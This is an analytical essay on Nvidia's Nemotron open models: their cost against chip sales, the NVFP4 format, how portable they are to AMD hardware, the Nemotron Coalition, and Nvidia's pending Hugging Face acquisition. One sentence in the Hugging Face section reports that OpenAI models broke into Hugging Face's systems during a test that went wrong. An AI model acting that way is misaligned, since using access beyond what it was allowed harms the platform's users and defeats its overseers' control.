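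Nemotron supports this defence by giving developers outside China an open model that Nvidia has tuned to its own hardware. In Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants To Be Your Open Source Model Provider*, Briski says that if Nvidia offers the best platform for developers, they will "choose our GPU". She adds that developers can't rely on a model whose maker has no plans for another, and that OpenAI had gone more than five years between open releases. This need for reliable releases seems to be one of the better arguments for Nvidia doing the work itself. Nvidia would benefit just as much from open models by Meta or OpenAI, but those companies don't depend on publishing them and could stop.

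This defence is imperfect because Nvidia's competitors can adapt Nemotron too. Spolsky's essay cites Sun Microsystems as a cautionary example. Sun sold computers and promoted Java, a programming language whose programs run on almost any machine, which made it easier for customers to replace Sun's computers with cheaper ones. A free model that ran equally well on every chip could likewise make Nvidia's chips easier to replace.

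### How much extra business would pay for the models?

Nvidia hasn't published an estimate of what it earns from giving models away. To cover the models' cost, it needs extra chip sales equal to that cost divided by its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product.

The $6 billion of cloud payments due in fiscal 2027 is a rough estimate of the models' annual cost, although some of that computing serves other purposes and the total leaves out other expenses. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of about 75% for its last two quarters, so it would need $8 billion of extra sales a year ($6 billion ÷ 0.75) to cover that cost. At the 71% to 72% margin it forecasts for next quarter, it would need about $8.4 billion.

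Eight billion dollars is about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the year, an estimated $424 billion. First-quarter research spending of $6.3 billion was 7.7% of revenue, which implies revenue of about $82 billion. Revenue was $96.2 billion in the second quarter and $115.8 billion in the third, and Xinhua reported a forecast of about $130 billion for the fourth.

Salaries don't change the result much. Catanzaro said in January 2026 that about 500 people worked more or less full time on Nemotron. If each costs Nvidia $1 million a year, which is only a guess, they add $500 million to the cost and about $700 million to the sales Nvidia needs to cover it.

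A target of 2% looks easy to reach, but nobody could tell from Nvidia's accounts whether the company had reached it. Its revenue grew by almost $20 billion between the second and third quarters, and its forecast for the fourth quarter has a margin of error of 3%, or nearly $4 billion, either way.

Giving models away could also lose Nvidia some chip sales, because some of its largest customers sell models and could respond by buying more of their chips elsewhere. Nvidia comes out ahead only if the sales it gains exceed the sales it loses by more than $8 billion. The table compares the lost sales with revenue from hyperscalers, which would be about $240 billion a year at the rate of the October 2026 quarter.

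| Extra annual sales due to the models | Gain after the $6 billion cost | Lost annual sales that would cancel the gain | That loss as a share of hyperscaler revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| $20 billion | $9 billion | $12 billion | 5% |
| $40 billion | $24 billion | $32 billion | 13% |

If the models brought in $20 billion of sales, a considerable success, hyperscalers could cancel the gain by moving a twentieth of their Nvidia purchases elsewhere. Only purchases moved because of the models would count against the gain, and these companies have other reasons to want their own chips. Still, Nvidia sells so much to them that even a mild reaction would cost it more than the models do.

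The sum is also too generous because it treats every sale linked to Nemotron as one that Nvidia would otherwise have missed. A company that adapts Nemotron might have adapted Kimi, DeepSeek or Llama instead, and run it on the same Nvidia chips. If three quarters of the $20 billion would have come in anyway, the models have added only $5 billion, which is less than they cost. Huang's own claim that free Chinese models are good for hardware strengthens this objection. The more models other developers publish, the less demand Nvidia's own models add, unless those developers favour other chips or stop publishing.

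Extra demand doesn't always lead to extra sales, either. Nvidia's annual report lists shortages of data centres, energy and capital among the things that could limit its revenue. A customer who can't get electricity for more chips won't buy them, however cheap the models are.

However, the calculation also leaves out the value of better hardware. If Nvidia's engineers learn enough from building models to improve its chips and win or keep 2% more sales, that alone would pay for the programme, even if Nvidia never released a model.

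If Nvidia has to train large models anyway to design its chips, as Catanzaro maintains, then most of the $6 billion is a cost of designing chips, not of giving models away. Publishing the models adds the cost of preparing and supporting the releases, some legal risk from the training data, whatever Nvidia could have earned by selling access, and any business it loses from customers who resent the competition. A fairly small increase in demand could cover the first few of these, but the lost business could run to billions of dollars.

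## How firmly do the models tie developers to Nvidia hardware?

Nemotron can pay for itself through chip sales only if its users run it on Nvidia's chips, and its licences don't require this. Nvidia can still make its own hardware the easiest or fastest place to run the models. How strongly this ties developers to Nvidia depends on what they are doing, because only some of the work moves easily between chips.

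Suppose a small software company wants to build a customer-service agent on Nemotron 3 Super, the middle model of the family. The company has to download the weights, choose a number format, find a program that runs the model, post-train the model on its own support tickets and serve it to customers every day.

### Weights, licences and recipes

The weights are the most portable part of the models because they are tables of numbers with no CUDA code in them. A company using the models may copy the weights to any machine, change them and use them commercially. The main charge is for NIM, Nvidia's paid inference software, which would cost $36,000 a year at list price for an eight-GPU server. The company can use free software instead.

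Nvidia's official support is narrower than its licences. Nvidia's *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b* (2026) lists eight H100s as the minimum hardware for Super. For Ultra, Nvidia (2026) specifies eight Blackwell chips, eight H200s or sixteen H100s. Nvidia's page for Lightning (2026) also lists only the company's own chips and describes its models as "designed and/or optimized to run on NVIDIA GPU-accelerated systems". The licences allow a company to run Nemotron on AMD servers, but it can't expect much help from Nvidia if something goes wrong.

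The training recipes are open source too, though they rely on routines that Nvidia wrote for its own chips. According to Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the 4-bit multiplications in pretraining use Transformer Engine and cuBLAS, two Nvidia libraries. Anyone repeating the pretraining on another company's chips would have to replace these libraries, but few developers will ever try because pretraining is so expensive.

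### How NVFP4 works

Nvidia publishes Super in a 16-bit format (BF16), an 8-bit format (FP8) and NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. A number with fewer bits uses less memory and moves faster between memory and the chip, but is less precise.

Four bits allow only 16 patterns, which in NVFP4 stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Most weights are far smaller than these values, so the format divides them into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale, a number that multiplies all 16 values. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, the scale is about 0.005, because 6 × 0.005 = 0.03. A weight of 0.011 in the same block is 2.2 times the scale. The nearest available value is 2, so the model uses 2 × 0.005 = 0.010 instead. A further 32-bit scale for the whole tensor (the full grid of numbers) keeps the block scales within the range that 8 bits can express.

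Each weight therefore takes 4 bits plus a sixteenth of an 8-bit scale, or 4.5 bits. The single scale for the tensor adds almost nothing. For a model with 120 billion parameters, the memory works out as follows (MXFP4 is a rival 4-bit format that AMD's chips use):

| Format | Bits per parameter, with block scales | Memory for 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 240 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | 120 GB |
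| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 67.5 GB |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | about 64 GB |

All 120 billion parameters count here, not only the 12 billion active ones, as Raschka points out in *Nemotron 3 Super Throughput Notes*.

The actual 4-bit version of Super is somewhat larger than 67.5 GB because Nvidia keeps the more sensitive layers at higher precision. Its software tested how sensitive each layer was to rounding and assigned formats to fit an average of 4.75 bits, which would be about 71 GB if applied to the whole model. The expert blocks, from which the model selects for each token, are all in NVFP4. The attention layers, which relate distant parts of a text to one another, use 8 or 16 bits. The main calculations in the Mamba layers, an alternative to attention that needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text, also use 8 or 16 bits. The embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, stay at 16 bits,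 and the router that picks the experts uses 32.

Blackwell chips can multiply NVFP4 numbers directly. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has fast circuits for FP8 but not for 4-bit numbers, and the still older A100 has neither. vLLM's instructions for running the model, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B BF16*, label the NVFP4 version "Blackwell only". However, an older chip can store the weights in 4 bits and expand them to 16 just before each multiplication, which saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. Nvidia offers this option for Lightning on both Hopper and the A100.

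Lambda, which rents out GPUs, tested Super on several generations of Nvidia hardware. Each test ran 32 requests at once, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request.

| Chips | Format | Tokens per second | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 B200 (Blackwell) | NVFP4 | 1,517 | 1,517 |
| 2 B200 (Blackwell) | NVFP4 | 2,057 | about 1,030 |
| 2 B200 (Blackwell) | FP8 | 1,847 | about 920 |
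| 2 H100 (Hopper) | FP8 | 1,116 | about 560 |
| 4 A100 (Ampere) | BF16 | 553 | about 140 |

On the same two B200s, NVFP4 was only 11% faster than FP8. The larger benefit came from fitting the model on a single chip, which avoids traffic between chips and gave by far the best speed per chip. To be competitive on this workload, another company's chip would need some 4-bit format and enough memory to hold the model, but not NVFP4 circuits.

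### What 4-bit numbers cost in accuracy

Nvidia pretrained Super in NVFP4 for all 25 trillion tokens, but kept a minority of layers at higher precision, including the last 15% of the network. As training went on, more of the corrections calculated for individual parameters came out as exactly zero, affecting 7% of parameters by the end. In a side experiment with the smaller Nano, training in NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as training in BF16 over the same trillion tokens, because NVFP4 rounded very small corrections to zero.

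To test whether training in NVFP4 harmed the model, Nvidia switched it to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens and trained it for another 1.6 trillion. Training error fell, but benchmark scores didn't improve, so Nvidia kept NVFP4 for the final model.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar check on Ultra. At three points in the 20-trillion-token run, Nvidia's engineers copied the model and trained the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's training error was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. Nobody has trained an Ultra in BF16 from the start, so this is an indirect estimate of how much the 4-bit format increased the error.

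Converting the post-trained model to NVFP4 also reduces its accuracy somewhat. Nvidia reports that the 4-bit Super kept a median of 99.8% of the BF16 version's score across its benchmarks. The score fell from 83.7 to 83.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and from 42.1 to 40.8 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. One of the larger drops, from 55.2 to 52.8, was on Multi-Challenge, which tests long conversations. A company building a customer-service agent should probably compare the two versions itself before it relies on the median.

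The conversion took less than two hours on one server with eight B200s. If a model loses too much accuracy, developers can train the 4-bit version to reproduce the original's outputs. Nvidia's *Enable NVFP4 Inference for Nemotron with Quantization-Aware Distillation* (2026) reports that this method restores accuracy to near the BF16 level.

Training in NVFP4 doesn't tie the finished model to Blackwell, because Nvidia also publishes the BF16 weights, which anyone can convert to another format. However, Nvidia doesn't list an 8-bit (FP8) download for Ultra, so H100 owners without a converted version need sixteen chips to run the BF16 one. NVFP4 may encourage Nvidia's existing customers to upgrade to newer Nvidia chips as much as it keeps them away from AMD.

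### Software for running the model

Nvidia's inference library, TensorRT-LLM, runs only on Nvidia GPUs. The main alternative is vLLM, an open-source program that also runs on AMD, Intel and Google chips. Nvidia also makes Dynamo, a program that distributes requests among many servers.

Switching the software that runs the model is fairly easy for the application. In Nvidia's examples for Lightning, the customer's program sends requests in the same format that OpenAI's service uses, whichever software runs the model. The customer would have to adjust some settings, such as the one telling the server how the model writes its calls to outside tools, but could keep most of its own code.

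Nvidia measured Ultra's speed with its own TensorRT-LLM software on its GB200 systems, but measured the competing models with vLLM. For Super, it tried both programs and used the faster one for each model. Ultra's published speed advantage may therefore come partly from Nvidia's software, and developers who run Ultra with vLLM on other hardware may not get the same speeds.

Nemotron works with vLLM from the day of release, at least on Nvidia's chips. vLLM (2026) announced support for Ultra on June 4, the day Nvidia released it. But in vLLM's launch announcements, other developers' models support a wider range of hardware. Google's Gemma 4 runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and on Google's TPUs. OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on Nvidia and AMD chips. Qwen3.8 comes in both NVFP4 and MXFP4, with routines written specially for Nvidia and AMD chips. The Nemotron announcements mention only Nvidia hardware,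 and Nvidia's list of downloads for Super includes no MXFP4 version.

This means that a Nemotron user with AMD servers may have to do work that a Gemma user has already had done for free. It doesn't prove that Nemotron runs badly on other companies' chips. Amazon designs its own chips, yet the announcement for its open model Ergo also names only Nvidia's.

### Nemotron on other companies' chips

*Local LLM benchmarks on AMD Strix Halo*, by a developer who publishes as slb350, includes a test of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni on a PC with an AMD processor and 128 GB of memory. This version of Nano also handles images, sound and video, but the test used only text. Nemotron produced 61.1 tokens a second, compared with 60 on the same machine for a Qwen model of similar size, also with 3 billion active parameters. The test showed no sign that Nvidia's model was slower on AMD hardware than a similar model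 from another company.

The test used llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on personal computers, and ran fastest with an open-source graphics driver. With ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, it ran at 56.8 tokens a second. llama.cpp also added support for the larger Super model, according to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8295*.

Running a model for one person at a desk is much easier than serving thousands of customers. With one user, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so the quality of the arithmetic routines matters less. Public speed tests of Nemotron on AMD's Instinct data-centre chips, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium are hard to find. Amazon's chips have their own software kit, Neuron, which supports particular model designs. Users contribute examples for other models, but these vary in speed and accuracy.

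*Efficiently Serving NVFP4 Models on AMD Instinct™ MI350X/MI355X Accelerators* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides good indirect evidence for AMD. It describes how AMD dealt with the growing number of open models available in NVFP4. Nvidia publishes NVFP4 versions of other developers' models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6. AMD's MI350X and MI355X can't multiply NVFP4 numbers. They use MXFP4, which has the same 4-bit values but puts 32 of them in a block and allows only powers of two as scales.

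Restricting scales to powers of two makes MXFP4 coarser. The ideal scale for the block in the earlier example was 0.005. The nearest powers of two are 1/256, which is too small to represent the largest weight, 0.03, and 1/128, which covers values up to about 0.047 and so spaces the representable values further apart than necessary.

AMD's engineers wrote a converter for SGLang, another open-source program for running models. As a model loads, the converter takes one layer at a time, expands its NVFP4 weights to 16 bits and rounds them again, this time to MXFP4. It doesn't change layers that the model's developer kept at higher precision. In tests on five models, loading took between 12 and 55 seconds longer, and the models then ran within about 1% of the speed of versions that AMD had already converted to MXFP4.

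Rounding twice did less damage than one might expect because the two rounding errors are almost unrelated and partly cancel. Errors of 3 and 4 units, for example, typically combine to about 5 instead of 7. The converted models kept between 98.7% and 100.7% of the original models' scores on a school mathematics test. On two harder tests, their scores differed from those of a simulation of NVFP4 by no more than the scores of repeated runs of the same model differed from each other.

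The tests by Zeng and colleagues show that the NVFP4 format alone is a weak barrier. They don't show how AMD compares with Nvidia on speed, because they compared AMD's chips only with themselves, and none of the five models tested was a Nemotron. Before the converter, AMD users could run NVFP4 models by expanding the weights before every multiplication, which AMD acknowledged was slower. AMD says its next chip, the MI455X, will have new instructions that turn compressed 4-bit values into formats the chip can multiply, which should further reduce the overhead of such conversions.

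Nemotron's Mamba layers could cause more trouble. Each new token updates their running summary of the text, so an early rounding error carries over into later steps. When Nvidia stored this summary in 16 bits instead of 32 on an early version of Super, accuracy held up, but the model wrote up to 40% more tokens to solve the same programming problems. Nvidia fixed this by rounding each value up or down at random, with the nearer option more likely, so that the errors tended to cancel. A team moving Nemotron to another chip could overlook this step, because its accuracy tests would look normal even as the extra tokens raised its costs. The team could instead keep the summary in 32 bits, but the model would run somewhat slower.

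Even on Nvidia's hardware, a portable setup can be slower than the one Nvidia recommends. In *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark*, a user of Nvidia's small desktop computer reports 23.45 tokens a second with the NVFP4 version and vLLM. In *Nemotron 3 Super: Updates Approaching Agentic Usability*, another user got about 14 on the same type of machine with llama.cpp and its own 4-bit format. The format explains at most part of the gap, because the faster setup also used speculative decoding, in which a small part of the model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once.

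### Post-training with Nvidia's tools

Post-training involves more of Nvidia's software than inference does. NeMo is the company's collection of tools for adapting models. According to Nvidia's *Llama Nemotron Models*, retraining all of Nemotron 3 Nano's parameters with NeMo takes eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, takes two.

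Reinforcement learning is more complicated. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. For Super, Nvidia used vLLM to generate the attempts, NeMo Gym to run the tasks and score the results, Megatron-Core to adjust the parameters, and NeMo RL to control the process. On software engineering tasks, for example, NeMo Gym gave the model a copy of a program to repair, then ran the program's tests.

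A customer-service company would put most of its effort into the tasks and the scoring. It might write a few hundred realistic complaints, with rules for judging whether the agent handled each one properly. These are ordinary data and programs, and the company can take them to any system. The training code is harder to move because it has to split the model across many chips and keep them synchronized. When Nvidia scaled this up to about 1,000 GPUs, it ran into hardware faults and software conflicts that hadn't appeared in smaller runs. A company that changed platforms could expect some similar problems.

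AMD users can do reinforcement learning without Nvidia hardware. In vLLM's *vime + ROCm* (2026), AMD's engineers announced that vime, an open-source framework for this training, runs on AMD's MI355X chip, and they supplied a ready-made package for it. A company using it would still have to check that vime handles Nemotron's unusual mix of layers.

After post-training, the company has new weights, normally in a 16-bit format, which it can convert to NVFP4 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips or MXFP4 for AMD's. It can therefore train on Nvidia's chips and serve customers on AMD's.

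### The lock-in argument and its reply

People who worry about lock-in can accept all of this and still argue that what developers do by default matters more than what they are allowed to do. Nvidia tests its models on its own chips, publishes working commands for them and provides the fastest format for them. A developer in a hurry uses those commands. A year later, the developer's company has monitoring tools, trained staff and a record of reliable service, all built around Nvidia's hardware, and switching to other chips looks risky even if it is allowed. AMD appeals to this worry when it advertises its own systems as free of "proprietary software lock-in".

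Open weights still leave a company that uses Nemotron freer than a closed model would. It can compare cloud providers and move when one offers a better deal, or it can drop Nemotron altogether. Gemma and Qwen accept requests in much the same form and are well supported on AMD chips, so a company that wanted to leave Nvidia could post-train one of them on the data it already has. If Nemotron ran well only on Nvidia's chips, such a company would have a reason to change models.

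AI coding tools could make it easier to leave CUDA. Much of the work is rewriting kernels, the short routines that do the arithmetic on the chip. AI models are unusually well suited to this because each new kernel can be checked against the old one, which should give nearly the same output for the same input. Nvidia already does something similar. Lightning's post-training data includes CUDA kernels written by AI models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and verified by automatic checks. The same method could produce kernels for AMD's chips, although models have probably seen much more CUDA code than ROCm code and may write CUDA better.

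A kernel that gives correct answers can still be slow. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM sped up another open model, MiniMax M3, on the MI355X. Their first working version produced 109 tokens a second per chip with 32 requests running at once, and a series of improvements raised that to 342. A company that had stopped at the first version would have paid about three times as much per token. AI tools can also help with this tuning, but the work requires repeated measurement on the real hardware, and each improvement tends to expose a new bottleneck.

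The models tie developers to Nvidia hardware mostly through speed and convenience, so the strength of the tie depends on how much a customer could save by leaving Nvidia. Some of the tie is technical, mainly the kernels for large-scale serving and the training software. Very little of it is legal, because the only parts that require payment or special terms, such as NIM, have free substitutes.

Suppose that moving to another chip costs $500,000 in engineering time and cuts computing costs by 20% (both figures are invented). A company that spends $100,000 a year on computing would save $20,000 a year and need 25 years to recover the expense. One that spends $50 million a year would recover it in less than three weeks. Nvidia's software therefore ties small customers to its chips much more firmly than large ones, unless somebody else does the engineering and shares it, as AMD did with its converter.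 That suits Nvidia's aim of finding buyers beyond the biggest cloud companies, but it does little to stop the biggest companies from switching, since they have the most to save and their own chips to move to.

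## What do the Nemotron Coalition and the Hugging Face purchase add?

Nvidia's tools make its hardware convenient for developers who have already chosen a Nemotron model. Two moves in 2026 affect what happens before that choice. In March, Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that help it build the models. In September, it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers find open models. The purchase matters more because Nvidia would own a site that competing chipmakers and model developers rely on.

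### Who contributes what to the coalition

Nvidia (2026) announced the coalition on March 16 with eight members:

| Member | Business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Expertise in models that handle more than text |
| Cursor | AI coding tool | Performance requirements from real use, and test data |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Tool use, long tasks and testing of agents |
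| Mistral AI | AI lab | Joint development of the first model |
| Perplexity | AI search engine | Experience in developing models |
| Reflection AI | Open-model lab | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | AI lab | Voice, and wider coverage of languages and cultures |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI lab | Collaboration on data |

The coalition's first project is a base model that Mistral and Nvidia develop together and train on DGX Cloud. Nvidia said it would publish this model and build the Nemotron 4 family on it. The other members help mainly with post-training, by supplying data, tests and advice. These commitments are loose, because Nvidia wrote that members "may contribute" their expertise and announced no amounts, deadlines or payments.

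Cursor's contribution may be among the most valuable, because Nvidia has no popular AI product of its own from which to learn where models fail. Cursor's customers use models to write software all day, so tests based on their work would measure whether Nemotron can do jobs that people already pay for.

Companies outside the original eight have also contributed. 박, citing The Information, reports that the start-up Prime Intellect provided 300,000 simulated environments for Nemotron 4, and that Cognition, which makes a coding agent, was in talks to supply coding data. If the model tried the task in each environment 16 times, Nvidia would have 4.8 million scored attempts to train on. Few companies could afford the computing for that, so Prime Intellect's environments are worth more to Nvidia than to most developers. On December 1, Nvidia announced that cybersecurity partners had joined the coalition.

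The benefit to members is less obvious, since anyone will be able to download the finished model. They can influence what it is good at, and they get a base model without paying for all the pretraining. They also remain free to develop their own products. Cursor and Perplexity buy access to closed models from the large labs, so a good free alternative would help them negotiate. Mistral's position is more awkward because it sells its own models, but it gets a leading role in a training run on Nvidia's computers.

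Nvidia also owns stakes in several of the coalition's members. It already backs Reflection and is discussing a takeover or a larger investment, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. It took part in funding rounds for Mistral, Cursor and Thinking Machines in 2025. Members that train or serve their own models are also likely to use its chips. The partners are therefore less equal than the word "coalition" suggests, because Nvidia invests in several of them, supplies the computers and puts its brand on the models.

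Until Nvidia releases the first Nemotron 4 model, nobody outside the project can measure how much the partners have improved it.

### What Hugging Face does

Hugging Face works much like GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A model's developer creates a page, uploads the weights and adds a "model card", a text file with a description of the model and instructions for running it. Other users can download the model, discuss it, or upload their own versions, such as one compressed to fit on a laptop.

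Many developers never visit a model's page. They write a line of code with the model's name, and Hugging Face's free software library downloads the files. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a post on an IT company's blog, points out that the library's code sets Hugging Face's site as the default source. Users can change a setting called HF_ENDPOINT to download from another site or a private copy (a "mirror"), but hardly anyone does so until they need to.

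A mirror that holds only the weights also lacks a lot of other useful material. The card for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, includes instructions for running it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which a developer with only the weights would have to work out again. The compressed versions are on separate pages by different authors, so a mirror would have to copy each of them too.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) wrote that more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on Hugging Face. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor, with more than 500 models, but that is under 0.02% of the total. No one can look through 3 million models, so search results and recommendations strongly influence what people try.

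### Why Nvidia is paying $12.93 billion

Nvidia announced its agreement to buy Hugging Face on September 3, 2026. It will pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion and set aside up to $1 billion in shares to retain Hugging Face's employees. Hugging Face's revenue was roughly $150 million a year, according to Fortune (2026), so the full price is about 86 times annual revenue. Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023.

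Hugging Face's earnings can't justify that price. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would need about $17 billion of additional chip sales to recover it. That is about 4% of Nvidia's revenue for one year, and the sales could be spread over many years. As with Nemotron, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the purchase led to those sales.

Fortune (2026) links the deal to Nvidia's need for buyers beyond the large customers designing their own chips. Many likely buyers already use Hugging Face. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), an analyst similarly argued that more competition among models and clouds would lower their prices and leave more of the profit for chipmakers. This applies Spolsky's advice to make complements cheap, but to a marketplace instead of a single product.

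In 2025 Hugging Face refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a valuation of $7 billion, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor. Before the sale, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. According to Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026), Delangue told CNBC that the company changed its mind over the summer, when it concluded that open-source AI needed more money and visibility than it could provide alone, and that he approached Huang. Huang said there were other bidders. They may have included Salesforce, which reportedly wanted to buy the company, according to SiliconANGLE.

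The best argument for the deal is that Hugging Face has become shared infrastructure but lacks the income to support that role. Delangue wants to grow from 18 million users to 100 million, and somebody has to pay for the storage, staff and security. Security became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that went wrong. Nvidia can easily afford these costs, and it has a stronger commercial reason to keep open models plentiful and free than a buyer that sold closed models would have had.

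Justin Boitano, who runs Nvidia's enterprise computing business, argued that regulators should welcome the purchase for a similar reason. A few companies control the leading closed models, and a stronger open platform gives their customers an alternative. This is a reasonable argument about competition between models, but it doesn't address the concern about the chip market, which Nvidia dominates.

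### What Nvidia has promised

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to "every model builder" and that developers would choose their own models, software, clouds and chips. Nvidia's hardware "will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face", and the site will continue to support competing chips.

Nvidia repeated the main points in an SEC filing. According to Artificial Studio, Nvidia committed to keep the platform open in line with Hugging Face's existing practices, let users upload and download what they choose, and support other chipmakers. A company can face legal action if it misleads investors in such a filing, which makes the promise more serious than one in a blog post. But the filing doesn't give developers or AMD a contract they could enforce, and Nvidia could later say its plans had changed.

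Delangue told CNBC that he and his co-founders would run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team", DW reported. Their presence should help keep the platform neutral at first, but they will be employees of a company whose main business depends on which chips developers use.

### How Nvidia could favour its own products

Nvidia could keep every one of these promises and still tilt the platform towards its own products.

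Hugging Face's search could start to favor Nvidia if it ranked models partly by speed and measured speed on Nvidia's chips. Users might find this helpful, and every model would remain available, but models tuned for Nvidia's hardware would move up the list. Outsiders could detect the change by recording the positions of a few hundred models every day, before and after the deal closes. If Nemotron rose without gaining downloads or likes relative to similar models, a change in the ranking method would be the likely cause. Popularity is a useful baseline because Nvidia's models don't dominate it now. A Qwen model from Alibaba became the site's most-liked model in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

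Default settings could have a larger effect. When a developer asks to run a model on a rented server, the site could preselect an Nvidia GPU and list AMD's chips in a menu below. Or the library could download the version in NVFP4, Nvidia's own number format, unless the user asked for another. Developers would still have a choice, as Huang promised, but many would accept the default. Someone could check for this by deploying the same model on each company's chips every month and recording which option the site preselects and how many steps each deployment takes.

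Huang also set no deadline for supporting competing chips. Hugging Face's engineers maintain widely used libraries, which often need changes when a new model or chip appears. If a new model worked on Nvidia's chips on the first day and on AMD's six weeks later, Hugging Face would technically support both. The libraries are developed in public, so anyone can measure how long AMD's engineers wait for Hugging Face to review their proposed changes, and compare that with the wait for Nvidia's engineers. A longer wait for AMD wouldn't prove much by itself, because Nvidia's chips have more users and so get attention sooner, but a gap that widened after the purchase would be better evidence of favoritism.

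Some customers worry more about usage data. Hugging Face can see which accounts download which models, how often and in what format. If a group of banks began downloading versions prepared for AMD's chips, Nvidia's salespeople could call the banks before they placed an order. Companies also keep unreleased models in private areas of the site. The research firm Gartner told product managers in its *First Take* (2026) to plan for their download data to become "NVIDIA's asset".

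Huang's announcement contains no promise about this data, and misuse would be almost impossible to detect from outside. Hugging Face could reassure customers by barring Nvidia's sales and chip-design staff from seeing records about individual companies, and by letting an independent auditor verify the restriction. Weakening its privacy terms would be a warning sign.

noze proposes simpler checks: whether users can still redirect downloads to a mirror, whether existing software still works with the site, and whether model cards can still include instructions for any company's chips. These would catch an attempt to close the platform. They would miss a change in ranking, a new default or a slow review.

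Hugging Face's revenue gives Nvidia little financial reason to stay neutral. Even if all $150 million of it were profit, Nvidia could make the same profit from $200 million of extra chip sales, about 0.05% of its annual revenue. Nvidia's reason to stay neutral is the risk that users will leave. Large companies can run their own mirrors, and Alibaba already operates a similar site called ModelScope. Small developers would find it harder to leave because they depend on the site's model cards, compressed versions of models and other users.

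Hiding models such as Gemma or Qwen would also cost Nvidia sales, because people run them on its chips too, while slow support for AMD's chips or Google's TPUs would not. Nvidia therefore seems more likely to favor its own chips in hardware support than to disadvantage other developers' models, and more likely to steer users gently than to exclude competitors. Artificial Studio compares the Hugging Face deal with Microsoft's purchase of GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018. GitHub survived, but Microsoft used it to bring many developers to its Azure cloud.

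### Where the competition authorities stand

As of December 4, 2026, Nvidia and Hugging Face were still waiting for regulators to approve the purchase, which they expected to complete in the first half of 2027. Delangue said that the changes in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed it. EconoTimes also reported that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had made the promises, as chief executive on November 23, and that he resumed the job on December 1, less than three weeks after leaving it.

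According to Stan, Reuters reported on October 28 that the US Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt competitors. These are the right questions, because when the two companies in a deal don't sell competing products, the main risk is that the buyer will disadvantage competitors who depend on the company it has bought.

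By October 29, the department had not publicly challenged the deal or issued a "second request", according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). A second request is a demand for detailed documents that begins an in-depth merger investigation and delays completion. US agencies don't normally announce these requests, so the lack of a public one is only weak evidence that the review is going smoothly.

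The questions overlap with a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and includes its purchases of Run:ai, which makes software for using AI chips more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The investigation is not proof of wrongdoing, but if Nvidia did so, regulators would have more reason to doubt that it would leave Hugging Face neutral.

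Nvidia made a similar promise when it bought SchedMD in 2025. Some AI specialists worried about access to the company's software, and Nvidia pledged to keep it open. Regulators could judge how reliable such pledges are from SchedMD's record under Nvidia, including how quickly it supports competing hardware.

Regulators have stopped a large Nvidia purchase before. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of its competitors use, for $40 billion. Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm complained, the US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. The case against the Hugging Face purchase is weaker, because copying open models to another site is much easier than replacing Arm's designs would have been. Regulators could also approve the purchase with conditions, such as equal access for all chipmakers, which would make Huang's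 promises enforceable.

### Competitors and developers

Some of Nvidia's competitors will make money from the sale. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face's 2023 funding round, SiliconANGLE reported, so Nvidia will buy their shares. Qualcomm, which opposed the Arm deal, now has a financial reason to want this one to succeed. For AMD, the payment may be small compared with what it could lose if its chips became harder to use with new models.

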